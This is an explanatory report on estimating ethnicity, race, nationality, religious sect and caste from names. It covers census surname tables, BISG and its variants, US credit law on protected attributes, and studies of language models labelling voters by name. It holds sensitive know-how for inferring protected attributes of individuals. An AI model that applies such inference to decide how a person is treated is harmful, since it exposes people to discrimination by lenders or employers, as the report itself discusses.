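# Governing language models that infer ethnicity or nationality from names

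## What it means to infer ethnicity or nationality from a name

Name-based inference is the practice of estimating a person's ethnicity, nationality or a similar attribute from their name, with or without other data such as an address. Regulators, health researchers and political scientists in the United States have used statistical methods to do this for years, mainly to find out whether some groups fare worse than others when no one recorded which group each person belongs to. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it without a table of surnames, and sometimes do it without being asked.

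Maria Lee is a hypothetical voter. A political scientist has her name and county on a voter list, but not her ethnicity. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) handles such lists with a one-line prompt that gives the model a name, a place and a set of categories, and tells it to return one category and nothing else. The label the political scientist gets back for Maria Lee is a requested inference, meaning one that a user or program explicitly asked for.

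Maria Lee has also applied for a car loan, and the bank's compliance team wants to know whether the bank turns down some racial groups more than others. It has no record of her race, so it looks up her surname. In the 2020 census 43.9% of Americans with the surname Lee identified as Asian or Pacific Islander, 33.2% as White and 15.3% as Black, according to *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?*, a web page that restates the census table. The team counts her as 0.439 of an Asian applicant, 0.332 of a White one and so on, and adds up such fractions over thousands of applications. (The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding or BISG, refines the fractions with her address.)

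Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to cook for a family party, and the chatbot remembers her first name from an earlier conversation. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked several chat models about food, clothing and rituals, with and without a first name, and counted how often the suggestions came from one particular culture. The name "Maria" shifted the answers most towards Mexico, then about equally towards the United States and Italy, and less towards Spain, Brazil, Peru and Portugal. This is silent inference, in which a name's associations change a model's output although nobody asked about ethnicity or nationality.

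The bank's fractions and the chatbot's menu point to different continents, and either may be wrong about her.

### Why names carry information, and why they mislead

A surname usually preserves a trace of the language an ancestor spoke. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), a paper on estimating group membership from lists of typical names, mentions that surnames ending in "dez" are often Hispanic and that names starting with "zh" are more likely to be Chinese. Some surnames are strongly associated with one group. In the 2020 census, 91% of people with the surname Garcia chose Hispanic (U.S. Census Bureau, *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States*, 2026). In the 2010 figures, more than 98% of people with the surname Xiong were Asian and more than 87% of those with the surname Washington were Black (U.S. Census Bureau, *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, 2017). Washington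 is an English name, so its association with Black Americans can be found only by counting people, not from a rule about spelling.

Surnames are also more concentrated in some groups than in others. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans cover 14.2% of them, while the ten most common among people who identify as White alone cover 4.4%. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the U.S. Census Bureau's names project, attributes the Hispanic figure to a single language of origin. Migration also changes the mix of surnames. Between 2010 and 2020, all but one of the fastest-growing surnames in the top thousand were predominantly Asian. The exception was Ali, which is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East, so it is better evidence of religion than of place. First names change with fashion. The most popular names for babies born in 2020 overlap little with the most popular names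 in the whole population that year, so a list of "typical" first names for any group goes out of date.

Lee is an old English surname, and it is also a common way of writing a Chinese surname and a Korean one in Latin letters. Giving every American with the surname the most probable label, Asian, mislabels 56% of them. The error is larger in some places. When Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list Asian surnames, it included Lee, although most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. The most probable label can also change over time. In the 2000 census, White was the largest group among people with the surname Lee, at 40.1% against 37.8% for Asian and Pacific Islander, but by 2010 the order had reversed. A researcher who kept only the top category would therefore have changed the label for every Lee from White to Asian and Pacific Islander.

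Marriage, adoption and mixed parentage also make surnames a less reliable guide to ethnicity. Maria Lee may have taken her husband's surname. Adopted children commonly have their adoptive parents' surname, and children of mixed couples often have only one parent's surname. The share of people with the surname Lee who reported two or more races rose from 2.3% in 2000 to 4.2% in 2020. Pawar and colleagues point out that immigrants and people in diaspora communities may have a name from one culture and an upbringing in another.

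Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another script, can change what a model infers from a name, as well as merge names that used to be distinct. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to predict people's maths competition scores from their names alone. With prompts in Thai, Chinese names ranked sixth among nine ethnic groups when written in Thai script, and first when written in Latin letters.

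### Ancestry is not citizenship

Researchers use the word "ethnicity" loosely. Dasanaike uses it to cover race, caste and religious sect, and Chasalow and colleagues treat race, ethnicity and group as interchangeable. This is mostly harmless in statistics, because the calculations are the same whatever the categories are, but the distinctions matter in law and to the people being classified.

On American forms, race is a short list of official categories from which people choose, with Hispanic origin as a separate item in the census. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares ancestry, language or culture, and it can be much more specific than race. The census category "Asian", for example, includes Punjabis, Koreans and Hmong. National origin is the country a person or their ancestors came from. Nationality, in the sense of citizenship, is a legal tie to a state, and names are a poor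 guide to it.

In 2026 the American politician Vivek Ramaswamy announced that his daughter's name was Savithri, and, as Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo recount, people on social media objected that the name was not American enough. The name does suggest Indian ancestry, and probably a Hindu family, but no one could have inferred the child's citizenship from it. Her father had run for president of the United States, an office open only to natural-born citizens. US credit rules also distinguish ancestry from citizenship. A lender may not normally ask about an applicant's national origin, but it may ask about permanent residence and immigration status.

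Work on "nationality prediction" tends to blur the difference between where a name is common and which citizenship a person holds. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one system whose developers tested it on the names of Olympic athletes. Such a system can score well simply because most people with typically Japanese names are Japanese citizens. But it estimates where a name is common, so it will tend to fail for emigrants and their grandchildren, who are also the people most likely to suffer if an official or an employer treats the guess as a fact about citizenship.

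Names can also indicate religion and caste, but how much they reveal depends heavily on the place. Lebanon's voter roll records religious sect, so Dasanaike could check guesses against it. Shia names there often include religious markers such as Hussein and Ali, while Maronites, who belong to an Eastern Catholic church, frequently have names with French-influenced forms. Caste is an inherited social rank in South Asia. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, surnames such as Paswan and Chamar mark a family as one of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 97.3% of the people sampled correctly. Among village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names lack consistent caste markers, it classified 48% correctly. Each figure rests on only 75 people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

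### Why the attribute is missing

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. Different statutes protect different attributes. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. It does not name caste or citizenship.

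The same body of law is the main reason American lenders don't know these things about their customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the act. Its guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), says that creditors generally may not request or collect information about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions cover a lender's tests of its own compliance and the monitoring of loans secured by real estate, so mortgage lenders usually have the data and car lenders usually don't. The reason for the ban is that a loan officer can't act on information that isn't in the file. But without that information, the bank can't find out by simple counting whether it refuses Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same finances.

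When ethnicity is missing from health records, the reason is less often prohibition than that staff don't ask or patients don't answer. Chasalow and colleagues mention privacy concerns and the sensitivity of collecting the information. France bars most collection of racial and ethnic data, and Turkey, according to Dasanaike, avoids collecting it because the subject is politically sensitive. EU and UK data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as "special category data", which it protects most strictly.

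When analysts don't know a person's ethnicity or nationality, they use a proxy, which is observable information that stands in for it, such as a surname or neighbourhood. They check proxies against self-report, which is how people describe themselves. Many tests of name-based methods use voters from Florida and North Carolina because voter registration there includes self-reported race. Self-report is imperfect, since people can only choose among the boxes on the form and may choose differently on another day. Even so, a surname table is not grounds for overriding Maria Lee's statement that she is White.

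### Measuring groups and treating individuals

Suppose the bank now holds its fractions for Maria Lee. It can use them for measurement, pooling them with everyone else's to estimate approval rates by race and look for a gap. In that case the 0.439 has no effect on her loan. Or it can use them for treatment, letting the number affect her interest rate, the documents she has to produce or the advertisements she sees. Almost everything that matters ethically and legally depends on which use the bank chooses, even though the number is the same in both cases.

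Errors also have different effects in measurement and treatment. When measuring disparities, the bank can be very unsure about each Lee and still get a nearly correct estimate for the group, provided the probabilities are right on average and it doesn't round them into labels. When the bank uses a guess to decide how to treat someone, a wrong guess affects that person directly, but a correct one may be no better. This is easy to miss when researchers report that a new model is more accurate than the old tables. Greater accuracy makes a survey of disparities more trustworthy, but it also helps a lender who wants to avoid Hispanic customers do so.

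Credit regulation already makes this distinction for data that a lender asks for directly. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars lenders from judging creditworthiness with information they may use only to test their own compliance. Treating people differently by ethnicity can also be meant to help them. Lenders have run special-purpose credit programmes for groups that would otherwise not get loans, and until the 2026 rule a for-profit lender could make race or national origin a condition of entry. Someone who thinks such programmes were fair may well still object to assigning ethnicity by surname.

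American discrimination law has two further terms that don't match this distinction exactly. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. A bank commits disparate treatment if it quotes higher rates to people with surnames like Garcia because they are probably Hispanic, even if the word "Hispanic" appears nowhere in its files. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. An example would be a minimum loan size that excludes far more Black applicants than White ones and serves no real business need. In credit law, the corresponding test is called the "effects test".

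Measurement matters most for disparate impact, because a neutral rule looks harmless until someone compares outcomes across groups. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules in April 2026, but disparate-impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws.

### When nobody chose to infer

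Maria Lee's chatbot does not fit either use well. It changed what one person received, so in effect it treated her differently. Yet no one decided to estimate her ethnicity, and there may be no recorded label or probability to inspect. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "implicit personalization" for the wider phenomenon, in which a model quietly tailors its recommendations to the demographic associations of what a user writes, such as slang or a mention of a holiday.

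How often names affect a model's answers depends on which effects are counted. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that associations of a user's name with gender, race or ethnicity led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and that answers were equally good across groups. But a language model rated the answers, and it agreed with human raters less often about racial and ethnic stereotypes than about gender stereotypes, so the 0.1% figure is less reliable for race and ethnicity than for gender. The figure also probably excludes effects such as suggesting a menu of Mexican dishes to a user named Maria, which would probably not count as a harmful stereotype.

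A model can react to the presence of a name without reacting to the ethnicity it suggests, so only a difference in its answers between one name and another is evidence of silent inference. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) placed first names in a simulated chatbot memory and asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. Adding a name changed the answers, but names typical of Black and of White Americans changed them in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 across prompts and an average gap between the two groups close to zero.

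I don't think this contradicts the cooking and clothing results.

Tonneau and colleagues asked questions where ethnicity should make no difference, and allowed the models to answer only with a yes, a no or a number. A question about dinner, by contrast, leaves a model free to pick a cuisine. The models' answers differed between groups more often when they were told outright that the user was Black than when they were given a name, so a name is not interchangeable with a stated identity.

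Silent inference is also hard to fit into the legal terms. Under the CFPB's 2026 wording, a neutral criterion counts as a forbidden proxy if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". If a lender's chatbot gave vaguer advice to customers with certain names, it might be hard to find anyone who had that intention. Disparate impact, which does not depend on intent, seems to fit better, but the bureau has just removed it from its credit rules.

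## How surname-and-address methods estimate race

Counting Maria Lee as 0.439 of an Asian applicant ignores where she lives. A Lee in Seattle is much more likely to be Asian than a Lee in a county with hardly any Asian residents, so BISG also uses the address. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the standard version in 2009, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). Most later methods try to fix one of its faults.

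### Combining a surname with an address

BISG uses two sets of census tables. The surname table gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial group, written P(race | surname) and read as "the probability of race given surname". The latest edition, the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), covers the 156,621 surnames that occurred at least 100 times. The population tables give the racial make-up of a county, neighbourhood or single block, written P(race | place).

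To combine the two, BISG starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that someone belongs to a group, given their surname and place, is proportional to the size of the group multiplied by the share of its members who have that surname and live in that place:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname, place | race)

The method then assumes that surname and place are independent within each racial group. In other words, once we know that a person is Hispanic, her address tells us nothing more about her surname. This lets us split the last term in two:

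P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

The census tables run the other way, from surnames to races, so we apply Bayes' rule again. P(surname | race) is proportional to P(race | surname) / P(race), and the same goes for place. Substituting both gives the usual formula:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every group and then divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The formula divides by P(race), the group's share of the national population, because the surname and place figures both reflect the group's size, and multiplying them would count it twice. The formula therefore scales each group's surname share by how over- or under-represented the group is locally.

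### One Johnson in two counties

Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026), a blog post, applies the method to an imaginary customer, Mary Johnson of Essex County, New Jersey. Johnson is the second most common surname in the country, with 1,932,812 holders in the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*. Based on surname alone, the post gives her a 54.4% chance of being White and a 34.4% chance of being Black. Its results for Essex imply that the county is roughly 27% White, 38% Black and 24% Hispanic, and the following calculation uses those shares.

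| Group | Johnsons | US population | Essex County | Essex ÷ US | Johnsons × ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.4% | 57.8% | 27% | 0.47 | 0.254 | 17.4% |
| Black | 34.4% | 12.1% | 38% | 3.14 | 1.081 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic | 2.7% | 18.7% | 24% | 1.28 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0.7% | 5.9% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.4% |
| Everyone else | 7.7% | 5.5% | 6% | 1.09 | 0.084 | 5.8% |

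The products add up to 1.460, and dividing 1.081 by that total gives a 74.0% probability that the customer is Black. Based on the surname alone, the customer was probably White.

If she instead lived in an invented county that is 90% White, 3% Black, 4% Hispanic, 1% Asian and 2% everyone else, the White ratio would be 1.56 and the Black ratio 0.25. The same steps would then give her an 87.5% probability of being White and an 8.8% probability of being Black. Her surname still affects the estimate, since 8.8% is almost three times the Black share of the county. Only Mary Johnson's county differs between the two calculations. The probabilities describe people named Johnson in a given county, and she may not be typical of them.

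### When surname and place are not independent

The independence assumption is false when the surnames common within a racial group vary from place to place. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, and Manhattan, across the river, where Asian surnames are much more likely to be Chinese. The surname Park is both Korean and English, and BISG assumes that Asian residents of both places have it at the same national rate. If the true rate is higher in Fort Lee and lower in Manhattan, BISG underestimates the probability that a Park in Fort Lee is Asian and overestimates it for a Park in Manhattan.

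Greengard and Gelman tested how much error the independence assumption causes on its own. They calculated all the inputs from Florida's voter file and then used BISG to predict the race of the same voters, so any error had to come from that assumption. The statewide totals were good, with 0.6% too few Asian and Pacific Islander voters and 1.9% too many Hispanic voters. The county totals were much worse. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties.

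The state total for Hispanic voters was slightly too high, so overcounts in the few remaining counties must have more than offset the undercounts in the others. A lender that does business in only some of the counties can't rely on the errors offsetting each other.

### Calibration

A method is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. Researchers check this by taking people whose self-reported race they know, sorting them into bins by predicted probability, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share who belong to the group. Calibration allows a bank to estimate how many of its applicants belong to a group by adding up their probabilities. If 1,000 applicants each have a 0.3 probability of being Black, and the method is calibrated for applicants like these, then about 300 of them are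 Black, although the method can't identify which ones.

A calibrated method can still be useless for finding disparities. For example, a method that gave every American the same probabilities, equal to the national shares (such as 12.1% Black), would be perfectly calibrated for the country as a whole. Calibration also holds only for a particular population. BISG's usual inputs describe everyone in the United States, and the people who apply to one bank for car loans may differ from others with the same surnames and addresses.

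Greengard and Gelman improve the calibration by raking, an old survey technique that rescales a table until its totals match figures from other sources. They calculate BISG probabilities for every registered voter in a state, then adjust them until the racial totals match a Census Bureau survey of voters and the number of people with each surname in each county matches the voter file. In a test where BISG relied on census and survey inputs, as it normally does, raking cut the average error in Florida from 10% to 4%.

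A blog post about the software for this method, *all the little decisions we have to make when developing public facing software* (2025), uses Maria's surname, Lee, as an example. For a Lee in Spokane County, Washington, where about 2% of residents are Asian, BISG gives a 27% probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander, and the raked version gives 11%. In King County, which contains Seattle and is almost 20% Asian, the figures are 75% and 52%. Washington does not publish voters' race, so it is hard to tell which figures are more accurate.

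In both counties, the correction reduces the odds of Asian against White to about a third of what they were. The reduction is nearly the same because raking to these totals amounts to fitting one multiplier per racial group for the whole state. This corrects the state's totals and improves many county totals, but it cannot account for people named Park being mostly Korean in one town and mostly English in the next.

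### First names, false zeros and missing surnames

Standard BISG gives the same answer for Maria Lee and for a neighbour called Wei Lee. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Ioan Voicu proposed in 2018 and tried out on mortgage lending, adds the first name as a third piece of evidence:

P(race | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(race | first name) × P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race)²

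The national share is now squared because three inputs reflect it instead of two. In the blog post's calculation for Mary Johnson of Essex County, adding the first name lowers the probability of being Black from 73.9% to 71.6% and of being Hispanic from 2.4% to 0.4%, and raises the probability of being White from 17.7% to 24.8%.

BIFSG also assumes that first names and surnames are independent within each racial group. This assumption is especially doubtful for Asian Americans, since a Vietnamese first name usually goes with a Vietnamese surname. Adding first names does not always improve the estimates. When Chasalow and colleagues used both methods to estimate what share of each racial group in Florida and North Carolina were registered Democrats, first names reduced the typical county error in five of eight comparisons. The exceptions were Black voters in both states and White voters in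 North Carolina.

Errors in the census are a separate problem. Suppose the tables show no Black residents on a block. BISG then multiplies by zero and gives a man called Washington who lives there a 0% probability of being Black, although most people with his surname are. The zero may be wrong, because people move after the census and the Census Bureau adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. (This noise even produces negative numbers of people in the research edition of the 2020 name tables.) In 2022 Kosuke Imai, a political scientist and statistician at Harvard, and two co-authors introduced a fully Bayesian version, fBISG, which treats census counts as imperfect measurements of the true ones. It interprets a zero as "probably few", so a strongly associated surname can outweigh it. Imai and his co-authors also added names from the voter files of six Southern states, including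 338,000 surnames.

That addition helps with the largest gap in the inputs, which is surnames missing from the official table. The Commercial Dispatch's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the US* reports that the 2020 census recorded 7.8 million different surnames. The table lists about 2% of them, which cover 90.2% of the population. For everyone else, BISG usually uses the national racial shares in place of P(race | surname). These cancel against P(race) in the formula and leave only P(race | place), so the surname has no effect.

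This affects about a tenth of the population, but the share differs by race. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that the table omits the surnames of 16% to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. A cut-off of 100 occurrences removes many surnames that are common abroad but still rare in the United States.

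Dasanaike and Imai's remedy, eBISG, estimates the racial shares of unlisted surnames from similar names. A text embedding model turns each surname into a list of 1,024 numbers, and names with similar spelling or linguistic roots get similar numbers. Dasanaike and Imai trained a neural network to predict the racial shares of the listed surnames from these numbers, then applied it to the unlisted ones. A second version does the same for first names. A third uses first, middle and last names together, which avoids assuming that they are independent, but it has to be trained on voters whose race is known. They used two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina.

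They tested all three on a million voters each from North Carolina and Florida. Among North Carolina voters whose surnames were not in the table, standard BISG misjudged the Hispanic share of a neighbourhood by 12.2 percentage points on average. The surname version reduced this error to 9.6 points and the full-name version to 3.0. Among all the state's voters, the error fell only from 4.5 points to 4.0, because most people's surnames are already in the table. The full-name version was no better than standard BISG for American Indians and Alaska Natives. It may also do worse outside the South, where the mix of names is different.

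### Groups and countries without a name table

All these methods need a table showing how many people with each name belong to each group. The Census Bureau publishes one for a few broad categories, but no such table distinguishes Korean Americans from Chinese Americans, and most other countries have no table at all. Chasalow and colleagues' method, ℓBISG (the ℓ stands for "list"), replaces the table with lists of typical names, which a language model can write.

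For Florida, they asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash for surnames typical of each racial group, with separate prompts for different origins. The Asian prompts, for example, covered Chinese surnames, Indian surnames, Vietnamese and Filipino surnames, and Korean and Japanese surnames. They ran each prompt six times, asking for 300 surnames each time, and kept the 1,000 most frequent surnames for each group. Almost all were real surnames, and at least 97% of each list appears in the census table. A second model then uses a surname's embedding to estimate how likely the surname is to be on each list. This estimate, called the "list score", is also available for surnames that are on no list.

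A list score doesn't account for the size of each group, so it isn't the probability that a person belongs to the group. Because the Asian list included Lee, that surname and similar ones receive a high Asian score even in Florida, where only about 2% of voters are Asian and most Lees are not. Of the voters whose surname was on the model's Asian list, 17% were Asian, compared with 64% for a list of the same length built from census data. For White voters, the scores are often too low, because a thousand surnames cover only 31% of them.

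The method uses geography to fill in the missing information. It first sorts surnames with similar list scores into clusters, 7,500 of them in Florida, and then compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives. For example, suppose one cluster makes up 2.4% of the names in a district that is 10% Asian, and 8% of the names in a district that is 50% Asian. If Asian residents have these names at the same rate in both districts, and so does everyone else, the rates must be 15% for Asian residents and 1% for other people. Bayes' rule then gives a person in the cluster a 62.5% probability of being Asian in the first district and a 94% probability in the second. This calculation doesn't require knowing any individual's race. With many districts and groups, the method finds the best-fitting rates by regression.

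ℓBISG still requires independence, but between surname clusters and places rather than between individual surnames and places. If the Hispanic residents of one county are mostly Mexican and those of another mostly Cuban, their surnames will differ, which breaks the BISG assumption. ℓBISG can tolerate this as long as the Mexican and Cuban surnames fall into the same clusters. A poor list produces uninformative clusters, which moves the estimate towards what the address alone would give, but it does not by itself bias the results.

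Chasalow and colleagues first tested ℓBISG on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. It identified White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida almost as well as standard BISG, without any name table. It did worse for Black voters and worse still for Asian voters, whose list was the weakest. Its calibration was broadly similar to BISG's, and neither method was well calibrated for Asian or Hispanic voters. When they estimated the Democratic share of each group by county, ℓBISG's typical error for Asian voters was 0.7 percentage points larger than BISG's in Florida and 1.6 points larger in North Carolina. An American lender with access to the census table therefore has little reason to switch, except perhaps for surnames the table omits.

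The 1900 US census was a harder test and closer to the method's real purpose. Its 75.8 million individual records distinguish Chinese from Japanese people, but its published tables combine them into one Asian population for each county, so ℓBISG also had to estimate each group's local share. It used how often listed surnames occurred in each county, assuming that only Chinese people have surnames on the Chinese list and only Japanese people have surnames on the Japanese one.

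That assumption held well enough for the estimates to work, because only 0.4% of people who were not Asian had a surname on the Chinese list. Those people still made up 81% of everyone with a listed surname, because there were more than 300 times as many White people as Asian people. Some Cantonese surnames, such as Law and Hay, are spelled the same as English or Scottish ones. Chasalow and colleagues measured success by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a method ranks a group's members above everyone else. ℓBISG scored 0.52 for Chinese people and 0.72 for Japanese people, almost the same as when the researchers gave it the true county shares. Ranking people by the estimated county shares alone scored 0.12 and 0.37.

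The high probabilities were too high, though. Of the people given about a 97% probability of being Japanese, only 73% were. The average calibration error was only 0.001 because nearly every record in the census correctly had a probability close to zero. Anyone acting on the confident predictions should check the calibration of those predictions specifically.

In Lebanon, Chasalow and colleagues used ℓBISG to predict the religious sect of 3.66 million registered voters from their surnames and localities. It improved on locality alone for all seven large sects. The largest gain was for the Armenian Orthodox, for whom average precision rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Average precision was lowest for Roman Catholics, at 0.55, because they share surnames with larger Christian sects. Using the probabilities to estimate the share of young adults in each sect by district reduced the typical error from 5.9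 percentage points to 1.9. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so the researchers took each locality's sect shares from the same voter file they were trying to predict. This made the test easier than real use, because a researcher who needed the method would not normally have those shares.

A language model that can write lists of names can also estimate a person's group directly. Chasalow and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the probability of each group given a surname. ℓBISG gave more accurate disparity estimates than this direct method for most groups, and its probabilities were better calibrated in the 1900 census and for most of the Lebanese sects.

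## How language models read ethnicity and nationality from names, and how accurately

Researchers can use a language model to label a voter list without a surname table. They give the model a one-line prompt with a name, usually a place, and a list of categories from which it picks one. The typical prompt in Dasanaike's January 2026 study begins "Classify the race/ethnicity of this person based on their name and location." Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the prompt contains no examples of correctly labelled names and nobody has trained the model for the task. They usually set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so that the same name nearly always gets the same label.

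Language models learn by predicting the next word in trillions of words of web pages, books and news. This text often gives a person's full name near a word for their ethnicity, religion or nationality. For example, an obituary might describe a priest as Vietnamese American, and a news report might call a politician a Sunni. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which names go with which groups.

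In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, a follow-up from October, Dasanaike (2026) sets out the predictions that follow from this explanation. Models should be able to use first and middle names, as well as surnames too rare for the census table. They should work in countries without name tables and do badly where different groups share names. The evidence on rare surnames fits these predictions well. Among 2,288 voters in Florida and North Carolina whose surnames were missing from the 2010 census list, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the right race for 86.5%, compared with 42.9% for BISG, which can use only the address in such cases.

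### The test on American voters

For the January study, Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each of the Florida and North Carolina voter files, 2,500 each of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and compared the models' labels with the race the voters had reported. The study tested six models: Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and three models that anyone can download, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Given a full name and a county, Gemini was right for 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina, compared with 68.2% and 68.9% for BISG. The smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did worse than BISG in Florida, at 62.3%.

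Gemini's lead of about 15 points is not a fair comparison of the methods, because this version of BISG used only surnames and counties, while the models also received first and middle names. In October Dasanaike added a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. The table shows the percentage of voters each method classified correctly, by the information it received.

| Information | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
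|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 78.4 |
| Full name only | 82.8 | – | 82.3 | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Surname only | 69.7 | – | 68.3 | – |

With the same information, Gemini leads by five to eight points. Its accuracy falls by about one point without the county and by eight or nine without the first and middle names. BISG can't run without an address, so a language model's practical advantage is largest when a researcher has only a list of names.

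The balanced samples also put BISG at a disadvantage. BISG with first names recognises White voters better than Gemini does, and White voters are about 60% of the electorate in both states but only a quarter of a balanced sample. In North Carolina, its recall for White voters (the share it labels White) is 92.9%, against 84.4% for Gemini. Gemini has higher recall for the other three groups. In a hypothetical electorate that is 60% White, 25% Black, 10% Hispanic and 5% Asian, the North Carolina recall figures would make Gemini right for 83.4% of voters and BISG for 83.9%. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on whether the user gives equal weight to each voter or to each group. For someone looking for discrimination against Black borrowers, the balanced sample is probably the better guide.

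Classifiers trained on voter files are a harder comparison for language models than BISG. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared three language models with several of these classifiers on a fresh sample of North Carolina voters, 17,998 of whom reported one of the four main categories. The most accurate was pyethnicity, a neural network that uses full names, which was right for 78.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the one Dasanaike used, was given only the name and country and was right for 71.2%, counting voters it did not label as errors.

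Pyethnicity was trained on American voter files, which may include some of the people it was tested on, and its advantage did not carry over to an international list. In a sample of authors cited in political science journals, chosen to include many hard cases, its labels matched a human coder's judgement of race for 71.0% of authors, while Gemini's matched for 88.7% of those it labelled. The coder worked from public profiles, so these figures measure agreement with perceived race, not self-reported race.

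### Newer and larger models

Between June and October 2026, Dasanaike ran the same task on 35 models, using 2,000 voters each from Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. Thirty models beat standard BISG in all four states. With each model at its lowest reasoning setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version of BISG that uses first names in all four, and its lead in North Carolina was 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and two older Gemini models beat that version in three states. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek, either beat it or came within about two points of it in every state. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters beat it in any state.

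A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it does this task. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. A Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters correctly classified 66.7% of Florida voters, while a 27-billion-parameter model from an earlier Qwen generation correctly classified 72.4%.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 but lowered it by 12 or 13 points for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% to 33% because, with high reasoning, it labelled 91% of the sample White. These models may give too much weight to the fact that most Americans are White. This mistake lowers accuracy more in a balanced sample than it would in a real electorate, but a method that labels almost everyone White is useless for measuring disparities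 in either.

These results are probably uneven because the task needs little problem-solving. Once a model has learned which names go with which groups, the remaining errors mostly concern people whose names are typical of another group, and more reasoning can't reveal that a particular Mary Johnson is Black. This also suggests that accuracy on American voters won't rise much further, even with better models.

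### Recall or inference

North Carolina publishes its voter file, including each voter's race, as a free download. A model might have been trained on the file and memorized the voters' races. If so, its accuracy on the file would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a bank's customers. Dasanaike's follow-up tests for memorization in several ways.

Florida releases its file only on request, Alabama charges about $37,000, and South Carolina restricts bulk access. If memorization explained the results, the models' lead over standard BISG should be largest in North Carolina, but it is similar in all four states.

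People who registered after a model's training data were collected can't be in those data as voters. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 81.8% of a sample of North Carolinians who first registered in 2025, and for 84.5% of a sample who had registered by 2010. Each sample had only 400 people, so the difference could easily be chance, but the samples are also too small to rule out a real drop of several points.

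In a larger test with synthetic names, Dasanaike took 2,000 voters in each state and shuffled their surnames and their first and middle names within each racial group, producing full names that belong to nobody in the files. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5% in North Carolina and from 83.2% to 84.2% in Florida. It probably rose because shuffling separates the names of people like an adopted Korean American with an English first name and an English surname, and usually pairs each of those names with one more typical of the group. That makes the synthetic names slightly easier to classify than real ones, but a model that relied on remembering individuals should still have done much worse on them.

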